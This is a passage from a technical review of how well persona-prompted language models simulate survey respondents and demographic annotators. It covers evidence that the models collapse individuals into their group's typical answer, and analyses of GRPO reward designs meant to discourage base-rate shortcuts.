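*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without a persona on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, using roughly 2,350 respondents for each model. Each persona gave up to eight facts about a real American respondent, such as age, education, religion and income. Adding the persona changed accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama 2 13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3 4B. Neither change was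 statistically significant. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

The persona made little difference on most questions but a large difference on a few. The average can also hide opposite effects on different groups. With the persona, Llama's accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people on low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those on medium incomes, though neither difference was significant. The study doesn't show how much the personas could have helped, since that depends on how much Americans with different demographics disagree on these questions. A regression on the same eight facts would give an estimate.

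#### Judging texts as a member of a group

Developers also use language models as judges to rate texts in place of human annotators. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to rate how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are and how intimate tweets are. They compared each model's distribution of ratings with that of a demographic group, with and without the group's profile in the prompt. The change in similarity when the profile is added is essentially the gain that Wu and Bodhwani propose.

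The profile improved 10 of the 11 *base models*, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but only 5 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, whose average change was close to zero. When told to answer as a Black annotator, the instruction-tuned models matched Black annotators' ratings less closely than they did without a profile. Similarity fell by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

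Even a positive gain can have little to do with the group. Without a profile, the models rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Almost any profile pushed the models' ratings up, which brought them closer to every group's ratings. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which its group differs from other annotators.

Comparing two profiles removes this shared shift. For the instruction-tuned models, the table shows one group's average shift minus another's, calculated from the paper's figures. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

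| Task | Change of profile | Real difference between groups | Difference in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White to Black | +0.070 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Man to woman | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | White to Black | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | White to Asian | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Intimacy | White to Black | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy | Man to woman | +0.029 | +0.014 |

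The models come close to the real difference in two rows of the table. In the others they exaggerate it, halve it, reverse it, or predict a difference where people show almost none. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move the models toward stereotypes. That fits the offensiveness ratings, but the table as a whole suggests that the models have learned something about some groups and little about others.

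#### Somebody else's profile

Another way to separate a group's own effect from the effect shared across groups is to give the model someone else's profile. Wang and colleagues gave the model a respondent's eight earlier answers along with one of four complete demographic profiles: the respondent's own, a random other respondent's, one from the census, or one from a set of invented personas.

With the open models, including the respondent's own profile in the prompt improved estimates of the whole population's answers. Census profiles and invented personas produced most of the same improvement, so much of the benefit came from having some realistic profile in the prompt. Comparisons between groups improved only with the respondent's own profile, so matching the profile to the person mattered for those comparisons.

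The shuffled profiles also show where the models' group differences come from. Suppose a Republican's eight earlier answers appear next to a Democrat's profile. The researchers can group the prediction by the party of the person who gave the answers or by the party in the profile. If the gap between the parties is wider when they group by profile, the model is relying on the party label more than on the person's answers. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across the groups they studied. With the correct profiles, such a model can still reproduce known group differences, so the usual check on simulated surveys doesn't reveal its reliance on labels.

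### Attitudes, experience and starting opinions

Facts more closely related to the question can help more than demographics, though sometimes only slightly. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models predicted people's decisions about sharing personal data with AI systems. It described 1,000 people from five earlier studies by their demographics, experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy, or combinations of these. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched the person's exactly or, for questions on a scale from 0 to 100, came within 15 points.

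Experience and attitudes together raised average accuracy by 3.3 points, to 38.6%. In the three studies that recorded demographics, all three kinds of information together added 4.7 points, while demographics alone added the least. Attitudes alone often helped less than experience alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the "privacy paradox", in which people who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway.

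The gains were largest for people who differ from the average user in having strong privacy concerns and moderate experience of AI. For them, the accuracy of four leading models rose from 33.9% to 42.4%. It rose only from 35.4% to 36.5% for people with weak concerns and a lot of experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models wrongly predict that heavy users of AI will share their data freely.

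The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 36.3% without a persona and 40.4% with one that included experience and attitudes, while a question-majority baseline scored 48.8%. The baseline had an unfair advantage because it learned from the answers of the same people it was predicting. This advantage matters most in studies with many different scenarios, where only a few people may have answered the same one. The baseline led by only 1.0 point in the study where participants rated the same seven statements about group chats, and by 2.7 points in the one where they answered the same ten questions about chatbots. Gemini didn't beat the baseline in any of the five studies, so the persona improved its predictions but didn't raise them above the base rates.

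In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that one input mattered much more than the others when models predicted people's opinions. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Models then predicted each person's final opinion on a five-point scale from the comments and the person's first opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality traits.

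Deleting the demographics and personality traits made no consistent difference. The average gap between human and predicted opinions went from 0.055 to 0.073 points for Qwen3 32B and from 0.011 to −0.005 for GPT-5 mini. This is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Demographics and personality also did little to explain how participants changed their minds, so removing them shouldn't hurt a faithful model's predictions.

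When the models had to predict the first opinion from everything else in the profile, all six placed too few people at the extremes. Their predictions of the final opinions then also differed systematically from the participants' answers. The first opinion was clearly the useful part of the viewpoint, but it is also very close to the final opinion, since people often didn't change their minds. To show that it can predict how people respond to arguments, a model would have to be more accurate than a rule that simply repeats each person's first opinion.

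### Interviews and earlier answers

A model can fail these tests without taking a shortcut if demographics are weak predictors of what people think. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that they are. It cites a study by Hu and Collier in which facts about the annotators usually explained less than 10% of the variation in their judgments of texts, and one by Hwang and colleagues in which people with the same basic demographics agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of around 0.5.

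Fröhling and colleagues expect personas to help most on questions where people's answers vary a lot. When nearly everyone agrees, a model's default answer is often already the majority's, and extra facts can mislead it. The possible gain is also small. If 95% of people give the same answer, a model that always predicts that answer can improve by only 5 percentage points, even with perfect knowledge of each person. In some annotation research, however, personas work better where annotators agree, perhaps partly because those answers are easier to predict with or without a persona.

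Richer information can raise the limit considerably. Fröhling and colleagues report that in Park and colleagues' interview study, which Ziaei cites, models performed about as well with people's survey answers as with their interviews. Performance dropped significantly when the models had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found a similar advantage in a European survey of older people. Models given only demographics skewed their answers toward the population average and answered factual questions without the mistakes and "don't know" responses of real people. Only models given the respondents' other answers on related subjects reproduced how three factors in retirement saving interact.

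Other studies are less encouraging. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) summarizes research in which models given full personas were no more accurate than those given only demographics. In another study it cites, richer personas mostly helped models reproduce each question's average answer rather than the differences between respondents. Such a gain is an improvement in estimating base rates, even though it comes from adding personal information.

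The relevance of the information a model gets about a person may matter more than the amount. Fröhling and colleagues report that Hwang and colleagues gave models the person's three earlier opinions most similar to the question, and that this worked as well as giving them the person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions.

Earlier answers can also make a prompt nearly specific to one person. In Wang and colleagues' Pew sample, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers singled out 18%, and the two combined singled out 90%.

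Detailed profiles can contain the answers being predicted. An early version of Wang's profiles included the answers to seven of the questions. One of these questions was how many people the respondent can discuss intimate matters with. The correlation between predicted and actual answers to it was 0.85 when the profile included the answer and 0.04 when it didn't. A gain from a richer profile is convincing only if the researchers have removed such answers from it.

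### Do reward models use a value profile?

Some rewards come from a *reward model*, as in RLHF, rather than from a recorded answer. If the reward model's scores don't depend on the stated viewpoint, training doesn't reward the language model for using that viewpoint.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether reward models can choose the response that suits a particular user. It paired 18 combinations of values from World Values Survey respondents with 16 sets of style preferences, such as short or long answers and a warm or cold tone. GPT-4o wrote responses that differed in style and reflected opposing values. Given a user's profile and two responses, the reward model had to pick the one the user would prefer.

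The test balances the users' preferences, so a reward model that takes a base-rate shortcut by always favoring the same kind of response should score about 50%. The test therefore shows more clearly than most survey data whether a model uses a viewpoint, though the users and their conversations are partly artificial.

The six reward models included general language models acting as judges and models trained specifically to score responses. Information about either values or style raised accuracy by 12 points on average. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full one, so it clearly used the profile.

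Accuracy was much higher, above 99%, with only the relevant value and style preferences. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under those conditions. The full profile contained about 200 statements about values, so the difficulty seems to be finding the ones that matter for a given question. When the prompt included values, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

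The reward models also favored style over values, by an average of 33 percentage points, when one response matched the user's values, the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more. The long list of values didn't explain this, because the preference for style remained when the profile contained just four statements of each kind. A language model trained on such rewards could learn to sound the way a user likes while expressing values the user rejects.

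## When the group's typical answer replaces the person

Swapping the label in a prompt shows whether a model ignores the viewpoint, but not whether it uses the viewpoint too crudely. A model told that a respondent is a Democrat can give the answer most Democrats give, and then give the same answer for every other Democrat. Its predictions then differ between groups but barely within them. The models in Wang's country-label experiment came close to this pattern, since they could distinguish between countries but not between people in the same country.

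In the second form of the shortcut, the model predicts the group's most common answer instead of the public's. This is harder to catch because the model can beat the question-majority baseline and its answers change when the group label changes.

### Higher accuracy, wider gaps

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes/no question. In group A, 60% say "yes", and in group B, 40% do. The table compares the real answers with predictions made in three different ways.

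| | "Yes" in group A | "Yes" in group B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 60% | 40% | 20 points | – |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
| Sampling from each group's real shares | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52% |
| Each group's typical answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |

Predicting the group's typical answer for every member is the most accurate strategy, but it makes the groups look five times as far apart as they are and leaves out the 40% of each group who disagree with their majority. An exact-match reward favors this strategy because it is right 60% of the time, while a model that gives each answer as often as the group does is right 52% of the time. The same trade-off appeared on real data in Ziaei's training run, where accuracy on new questions rose while the spread of answers within countries fell to about a fifth of the human spread.

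Splitting the variance of the answers shows how large the distortion is. With $y$ as the answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and $g$ as the group,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid g)]}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid g])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

For the real answers, the variation within groups is 0.24 and the variation between groups is 0.01, so group membership explains 4% of the total. For the typical-answer predictions, the variation is 0 within groups and 0.25 between them, so group membership explains all of it.

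Some measures don't detect this at all. The distinctive profile correlation (DPC) is perfect because it ignores the size of differences. The overall share of "yes" answers is also right, at half for both the predictions and the real answers. Total variation distance detects the problem, since the predictions are 0.40 away from each group's real answers.

### What simulated polls get wrong

Errors that cancel out in the total also turn up in practice. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* looks back on the polling company's first test, in which simulated samples came within four points of the population's answers to common political questions. Within subgroups the error averaged 10 points, and it reached 30 in the smallest. Part of that is noise in the human data. If a subgroup has only 50 respondents, for example, its real percentages have a standard error of about 7 points. Noise of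 that size is unlikely to produce a 30-point error, though. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.)

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), Pew Research Center tested whether simulated respondents can reproduce high-quality polls. It used "digital twins", which combine a language model with detailed information about one particular person, often included in the prompt (Toubia, 2025). The twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

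In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another chapter of the same report, Smith and colleagues also found a pattern in the errors. The simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The typical-answer predictor in the table would produce both errors. It leaves out the dissenters within each group, which widens the gap between groups.

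This fits the group shortcut well but doesn't prove it. A model could weigh all the personal details in a profile and still output only the most likely answer for each twin. If the details are weak evidence, that answer will usually be the group's typical answer, and the simulated poll will look much the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the model's predictions for members of one group vary with the differences between those members.

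Pew Research Center's findings agree with the earlier research it had summarized that spring. According to Pew, AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much the public disagrees.

In another Verasight test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a model working from demographic personas misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump as approving of him. Its estimates for Hispanic and Black respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, the model put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both sides, and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Verasight concludes that a model can often infer the direction of a national partisan split but loses too much detail about individuals and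 subgroups to replace a survey. Giving the model more information about the respondents didn't reliably help.

Models exaggerate some group differences but understate others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by Sukiennik and colleagues, who found that models tend to compress all cultures toward a moderate global average. Wang's results are consistent with this, since the spread between countries in Qwen's answers was about a quarter of the real one. American politics may be different because internet text contains so many descriptions of what liberals and conservatives supposedly think, but neither study tested that. A model can make groups too similar to each other while also making the people within them too similar.

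### Too little disagreement within groups

*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, by Williams, Weeber and colleagues, measured how much answers varied within groups under two methods, both using Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Persona prompting names the group in the prompt. OpinionGPT fine-tunes a separate version of the model for each group on text from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members of that group answer questions.

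The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. For each group and method, the researchers sampled 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

Phi-3's default answers already varied less than people's. Persona prompting reduced the variance further in every group, often because the model gave the same answer nearly every time. OpinionGPT increased the variance, often above the human level, which overstated how much members of a group disagree. For liberals and conservatives, however, every version of the model varied less than the people did. Compressed variance is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends heavily on how researchers steer the model.

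Low variance can also make a simulation look more reliable than it is. A model that always gives a group's typical answer will reproduce its own results perfectly when someone repeats the survey. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports how Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested repeatability and accuracy separately with a survey about plant-based meat. They ran it in three weekly waves with real people and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become highly repeatable over time without becoming equally accurate at reproducing people's answers.

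Earlier models tended to make the opposite error. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested dozens of models on questions from a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options strongly influenced the answers. Many models favored whichever option was labeled A. Randomizing the order to cancel this out moved the models' answers toward an even split across the options, regardless of model size.

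If a model answers a yes/no question at random, its even split will be only 0.05 away from a group that splits 55/45 but 0.30 away from one that splits 80/20. It will therefore seem to represent the first group much better, even though it has used no viewpoint. Czolgowski and Iyasele instead summarize the study as showing that models match the majority response, but a model that answers at random favors no majority.

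Random answering poorly describes newer chat models. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 200 calls when told to split its answers 70/30. The order of the options still matters, however. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Ceron and colleagues' finding that models' political answers change with the wording and order of the choices. Varying the order was also one of the changes Jang and colleagues used to bring GPT-4o's answers closer to the public's.

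### Why a person's answers hang together

A person's answers to different questions are related because they often share causes, such as religion, upbringing, party loyalty or a general outlook on life. In an example from Williams and colleagues, people who consider family important may also value respect for authority, both of which could reflect a traditionalist worldview.

A model that predicts each question separately can get every group's percentages right without reproducing these patterns. Suppose groups A and B are asked a second question, to which 60% of A and 40% of B again say "yes", and 80% of the people who say "yes" to the first question also say "yes" to the second.

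| | "Yes" to both questions | Correlation between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 40% | 0.60 |
| Sampling each question from the group's real shares | 26% | 0.04 |
| Each group's typical answer | 50% | 1.00 |

The sampling model matches both groups' answer rates exactly on both questions, but its two answers for a person are connected only through the group, which explains very little. The typical-answer model, by contrast, turns each group's tendency into a rigid ideology, with everyone in group A saying "yes" twice and everyone in group B saying "no" twice.

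An exact-match reward favors predicting individuals correctly. If the model could do this, it would reproduce the correlations. But when the prompt contains little more than the person's group, the best the model can do is give the group's typical answer. Its answers would fit together more naturally if it were given the same simulated person's earlier answers. Williams and colleagues suggest generating whole questionnaires this way, with each answer depending on the ones before.

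#### Better percentages, worse structure

Their own experiment sampled every answer independently, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers they could correlate. Instead, they calculated the average answer in each of the ten groups for every question except 18 whose options have no order. Two questions are correlated if the groups that score high on one also score high on the other. The remaining 175 questions form about 15,000 pairs, each with its own correlation.

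They then compared the model's correlations with the human ones in two ways. The correlation between the two sets, $\rho$, measures whether the same pairs of questions go together in both. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures how much the model's correlations differ in size from the human ones. For a lower limit, they shuffled each question's human averages among the groups, which destroys the relationships between questions. For an upper limit, they compared two random halves of the human respondents.

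| | Questions: ρ | RMSE | Topics: ρ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

On individual questions, OpinionGPT did better than persona prompting. It brought the answer distributions closer to people's in all ten groups, compared with nine for persona prompting, and it improved more in eight of them. Persona prompting better matched the human pattern of correlations, scoring 0.158 to OpinionGPT's 0.090, although OpinionGPT still had the lower RMSE. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompting did better on both measures, and OpinionGPT's correlations no longer resembled the human ones.

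Both methods fell well short of the upper limit, which matters more than which one ranked higher. The test also used only one small model, and the Reddit users whose posts were used to train OpinionGPT are younger than the general population.

This reversal is possible even though the group averages come from the same answer distributions that OpinionGPT matched better. A model that matched the distributions perfectly would also have perfect correlations, but an imperfect model's errors can affect one measure more than the other. If a model makes every group too religious by the same amount, its distributions get worse but its correlations stay the same. Small errors in a different direction for each group leave the distributions close to correct but distort the relationships between groups.

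Williams and colleagues offer a similar explanation. OpinionGPT has a separately trained version for each group, and these can drift apart, whereas persona prompting uses one model for everyone. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that correcting a model for some groups changed how it treated others. They fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups out of 63 that it represented worst. This reduced its error by 16.8%, and all five groups improved, but the worst-represented groups shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

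Correlations between group averages are also a limited test of whether a model represents people. With only ten groups, a few strong contrasts, such as the one between Germany and the Middle East, could make two questions look closely related even if individuals don't connect them. A model that got every group's average right would also pass the test even if each simulated person's answers were unrelated to one another, as in the sampling row of the example. Ruling out the group shortcut would instead require complete simulated questionnaires and correlations calculated among members of the same group.

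Bisbee and colleagues examined another kind of structure, the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. They had ChatGPT rate feelings toward various groups on behalf of respondents to the American National Election Studies, then analyzed its answers with the regressions a political scientist might run on the real data. According to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the regression coefficients were wrong, and some had the wrong sign. But the overall averages looked good, and Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that later researchers have generally cited the study as an example of how well language models reproduce public opinion.

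### Is predicting the group enough?

For some purposes, a model should give a group's typical answer. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan used that answer as their training target, and it would be odd to mark a model down for leaving out dissenters whom the target also leaves out.

Averages can be useful in the same way. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the materials from 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. QUT, an Australian university, reports that the model's predictions correlated strongly with the real results. An experimenter choosing which message to test may need nothing more, because the aim is to learn how people respond on average. But exaggeration can still go unnoticed, because doubling every predicted effect would not change the correlation. Toubia cites evidence that language models tend to overestimate the size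 of experimental effects.

Defenders of group-level prediction can also point out that demographics leave most disagreement unexplained. Hu and Collier found that demographics account for less than 10% of the variation in most judgment tasks, which Czolgowski and Iyasele take as a realistic ceiling on what demographic prompts can achieve. A model given only someone's party cannot identify the Democrat who wants less assistance, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing that person.

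This is a good reason to use the typical answer as a best guess, but it counts against using typical answers to simulate people. If demographics explain less than 10% of the variation, more than 90% of it lies within groups. A simulated population should therefore contain a lot of disagreement among people with the same description, and that disagreement disappears if they all give the typical answer.

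Whether group-level prediction counts as perspective modeling depends partly on what someone wants to claim. A model that predicts the right distribution of answers for each group, including on new questions, models perspective at the group level, because its predictions change with the viewpoint as human answers do. The typical-answer model falls short even at the group level when it is used to simulate the group, since its predictions in the first example shift by 100 points where people's answers shift by 20.

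A stricter view is that only individual people have perspectives, not groups. No single Democrat is 60% in favor of "more", 30% in favor of "about right" and 10% in favor of "less". A person's opinions on one subject also shape their opinions on others, so a model would have to preserve those connections. This seems too strict as a definition, because it would exclude a model that correctly inferred how a country would answer an unfamiliar question. It is a sensible standard for digital twins, which are supposed to represent particular people, but they don't meet it yet, according to a study that Gupta (2026) covers in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

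Predictions about individuals need a separate test, such as Wang's correlations between predicted and actual answers within a country. Ma and colleagues' data could be used to run the same test among Democrats, because their prompts include up to eleven other facts about each respondent. A model that relies only on the party label would score about zero, however accurate it is overall. If the trained model can't predict which Democrats answer "less", its accuracy on Democrats comes from the party label.

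## Changing the reward so that the base rate earns less

An exact-match reward favors common answers. In GRPO, subtracting the average reward for a common answer from every reward on the question doesn't correct this, because the subtraction has no effect on training. On the assistance question, for example, "more" is right for 41% of the public, so a program would subtract 0.41 from every reward.

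### Why subtracting the base rate does nothing

GRPO compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If a program subtracts the same number $b$ from all their rewards, the mean $\mu$ falls by $b$ too. If it multiplies them all by a positive number $a$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ grows by the same factor:

$$(r_i-b)-(\mu-b)=r_i-\mu$$

$$\frac{a\,r_i-a\,\mu}{a\,\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

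*MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the same proof. In the earlier batch with five matches out of eight, subtracting 0.41 changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.59 and −0.41 but leaves the advantages at +0.77 and −1.29.

A more detailed baseline doesn't help. Suppose the program subtracts 1 from the reward only when the respondent gave the question's majority answer, so that a model earns nothing extra where guessing the majority answer would have worked. All eight samples are about the same respondent, so they all lose the same amount, and the differences between their rewards stay the same.

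Multiplication might seem a good way to give more weight to questions on which groups disagree, but GRPO cancels that as well. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which is about recommendation systems, shows that the squared advantages for a prompt always add up to one less than the number of samples, unless all the rewards are equal. A weight does work if the program applies it after the division, or divides by one number for all the prompts in a training step. (Multiplying only one of several rewards also works, because it changes their relative importance.)

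A useful correction must therefore differ between answers to the same prompt or change how prompts count in training. The calculations below for groups of respondents are derivations, and the studies discussed here do not test most of the corresponding designs on opinion data.

### Paying for what is distinctive about a group

One candidate is to reward an answer by how much more common it is in the group than among everyone:

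$$r(k)=\log\frac{p(k\mid g)}{p(k)}$$

This removes the incentive to use the base-rate shortcut. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group say "yes". A model that always says "yes" earns 0.29 for the first group and −0.41 for the second, averaging −0.06. A model that gives each group's majority answer averages 0.35. More generally, a model that gives every group the same answer can't earn more than zero on average, because the groups' shares average out to the overall share.

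The reward fails when a group favors the public's majority answer less strongly than the public does. Suppose 55% of a group and 60% of the public say "yes". The reward is −0.09 for "yes" and +0.12 for "no", so the best policy for this group is always to say "no", which is wrong for most of its members.

Giving a larger reward for rare correct answers has the same problem. If a match with the respondent earns $1/p(k)$ instead of 1, the average reward for answer $k$ is $p(k\mid g)/p(k)$. In the example, this is 0.92 for "yes" and 1.13 for "no". Balanced accuracy within questions weights answers in the same way, so it has this problem too.

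Economists have used almost the same ratio to explain stereotypes. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) propose that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. Their example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. People over 65 are overrepresented in Florida but make up only about 17% of its residents, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44.

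In Bordalo and colleagues' model, the distortion can be especially bad when groups are similar. They also prove that if two different groups have the same most common type, that type can have the highest ratio in at most one of them. So whenever two groups make up the whole public and share a majority answer, training on the ratio reward produces the wrong majority answer for at least one of them.

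Language models already tend to exaggerate in this way. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political scales. They compared the placements with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves, and measured the exaggeration as

$$\text{predicted average}=\text{real average}+\gamma\times(\text{real average}-\text{other party's real average})$$

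An accurate prediction has $\gamma=0$. The models' average $\gamma$ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for people given the same task. If $\gamma$ is the same for both parties, the predicted gap is $1+2\gamma$ times the real one, or about 1.9 times for people and 2.2 to 4.3 times for the models. The results varied widely between questions, and the models are now old. Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate, since a party can take more extreme positions than its average supporter. Still, a ratio reward would encourage exaggeration, an error models already make.

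GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies even tiny differences between them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* warns that when these differences are as small as the error in the estimated shares, chance decides which answer training favors. With 50 respondents from the 55/45 group, the standard error is 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point gap between the group and the public. In about a fifth of such samples, the group would seem to say "yes" more often than the public, and the reward would favor the other answer.

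#### A weaker correction

A gentler version keeps the exact-match reward but subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the base rate of the model's answer. The average reward is then $p(k\mid g)-\lambda p(k)$. In the 80/40 example with $\lambda=0.5$, a model that ignores the group earns 0.30 and one that uses it earns 0.45, a gap of 0.15 compared with 0.10 under the plain reward.

But no single value of $\lambda$ is safe for every group. When 60% of the public says "yes", the majority answer of a group that splits 55/45 stays the best choice only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and for a group that splits 51/49, $\lambda$ has to be below 0.1.

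Ma and colleagues tested DVR on opinions. It subtracts from the reward the model's own frequency for an answer instead of the public's, so the penalty shrinks as the model gives that answer less often. This is safer for groups whose views are close to the public's. But if the program measures the frequency within the batch, each reward depends on the other samples, and the usual argument for centering no longer holds.

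Gao and colleagues calculated that GRPO weakens a penalty for agreeing with the other samples. The penalty has none of its correct weight with two samples per prompt, a third with four, and three-sevenths with eight. They trained a model to match countries' answers on GlobalOpinionQA and measured the squared error on new questions, which was 0.20 before training. GRPO raised the error to 0.49 with two samples and only reduced it to 0.18 with four or eight. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole batch's reward, and it reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.08 with every batch size. A correction based on the public's fixed base rates avoids this problem because each reward depends on only one response.

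### Debiasing against a question-only model

Researchers in natural language inference remove shortcuts with a method that looks easy to borrow. They train a main model alongside a weak one that sees only the hypothesis, and multiply the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model has to learn only what the weak one misses. At test time they use the main model alone.

For opinions, the weak model would see only the question, and at best it would output the base rates $p(k)$. For the product to match the group, the main model has to output probabilities proportional to

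$$\frac{p(k\mid g)}{p(k)}$$

which is the same ratio as before. In the group that splits 55/45, the main model on its own would give "yes" 45% and "no" 55%, reversing the majority. Dropping the weak model makes sense when it has learned an accident of the dataset, such as crowd workers' habit of writing "not" in contradictions. Base rates of opinion are real, so the question-only model has to stay in the product when the system makes predictions.

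If the targets are individual answers, filtering out the examples that the weak model gets right distorts training just as it distorts a test set. On the assistance question, filtering would leave only the Democrats who didn't say "more". Of these, 75% said "about right", so the trained model would learn that this is the typical Democratic answer. Removing whole questions avoids this, because everyone who answered a remaining question stays in the data.

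*DynaCF* (2026) addresses shortcuts in reward models that score written replies. It rewrites the preferred reply to neutralize its formatting, length or tone, without changing its content or the rejected reply, and measures how far the reward model's preference shifts. This method would suit reward models that favor a user's preferred style over the user's values, as those in *EVALUESTEER* did. It doesn't address base rates, because rewriting a reply's style doesn't change how common its opinion is.

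### Paying only when both groups are right

A single reward can't show whether a correct answer came from modeling the viewpoint or from the base rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. When a checking program accepts wrong answers, the prompts, responses and rewards aren't enough to identify them, so training needs another source of information. A base-rate answer that matches the respondent isn't wrong in their sense, but training still needs extra information, which can come from asking the same question about a second group.

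Suppose a model answers the assistance question once for "Democrat" and once for "Republican", and a program gives credit only if each answer matches that party's majority. A model that always answers "more" earns nothing. A model that ignores the party but varies its answers can get both right at most a quarter of the time, by answering "more" and "less" equally often.

When the targets are individual answers, the shortcut still earns some reward. For one respondent from each of the 80/40 groups, always saying "yes" is right for both with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while giving each group's majority answer is right for both with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Ignoring the group now loses a third of the attainable reward, compared with a seventh under the ordinary reward. If the program pairs respondents at random, the best answer for each group is still its own majority answer.

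This stops being true if researchers keep only the pairs whose answers differ. Suppose 80% of one group and 55% of the other say "yes". In 77% of the pairs that disagree, the member of the first group said "yes". The best policy is therefore to predict "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second, although most of the second group said "yes". Training on majority answers has the same weakness if it includes only questions where the majorities differ, since a model can learn to predict that Republicans always think the opposite of Democrats. The training data also need pairs that agree, roughly as often as they occur in the survey.

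#### Making the pair count in GRPO

A bonus for pairs cancels out as before when it is added to an exact-match reward. Suppose a correct answer for the Democrat earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to how often the model is right about the Republican. The bonus is the same for every correct answer in the Democrat's batch, so it only multiplies their rewards by a constant. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves that GRPO's division removes such a bonus entirely when the basic reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong.

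Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, designed a version that survives. For each sample on one version of a question, the advantage is

$$A_i=(1+\lambda w)\,(c_i-\bar c_{-i})$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar c_{-i}$ is the average for the other samples on the same version, and $w$ estimates the chance that the model gets all the other versions right. They then divide by one number for the whole training step, so the weights remain.

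A model that always answers "more" gets no credit from this formula. All its answers for the Democrat are right and all its answers for the Republican are wrong, so every advantage is zero. But this also means that training can't correct the shortcut until the model gives at least one different answer.

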